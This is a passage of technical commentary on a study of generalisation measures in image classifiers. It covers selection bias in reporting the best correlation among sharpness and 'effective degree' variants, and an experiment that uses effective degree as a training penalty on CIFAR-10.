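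The study reports the best correlation over several versions of each measure, a weakness it shares with the results of Kwon and colleagues. It tried three radii for standard sharpness and five for adaptive sharpness. It tried effective degree in raw and normalised versions, and on ImageNet also with three ways of compressing the outputs. With only 27 points, the best of five unrelated measures would have an average correlation of about 0.23 by chance. Sharpness had a similar advantage from this selection, so selection probably does not explain why it did worse.

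The study also used effective degree as a penalty during training, which raised the small transformer's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, while SAM and its adaptive version barely changed it. Calculating effective degree on random pixels instead of real images only slightly weakened its correlation with the gap in ResNet-18, but the penalty no longer improved the transformer's accuracy. The two checks used different architectures, but they suggest that a measure can keep most of its correlation with the gap even when penalising it no longer improves accuracy.
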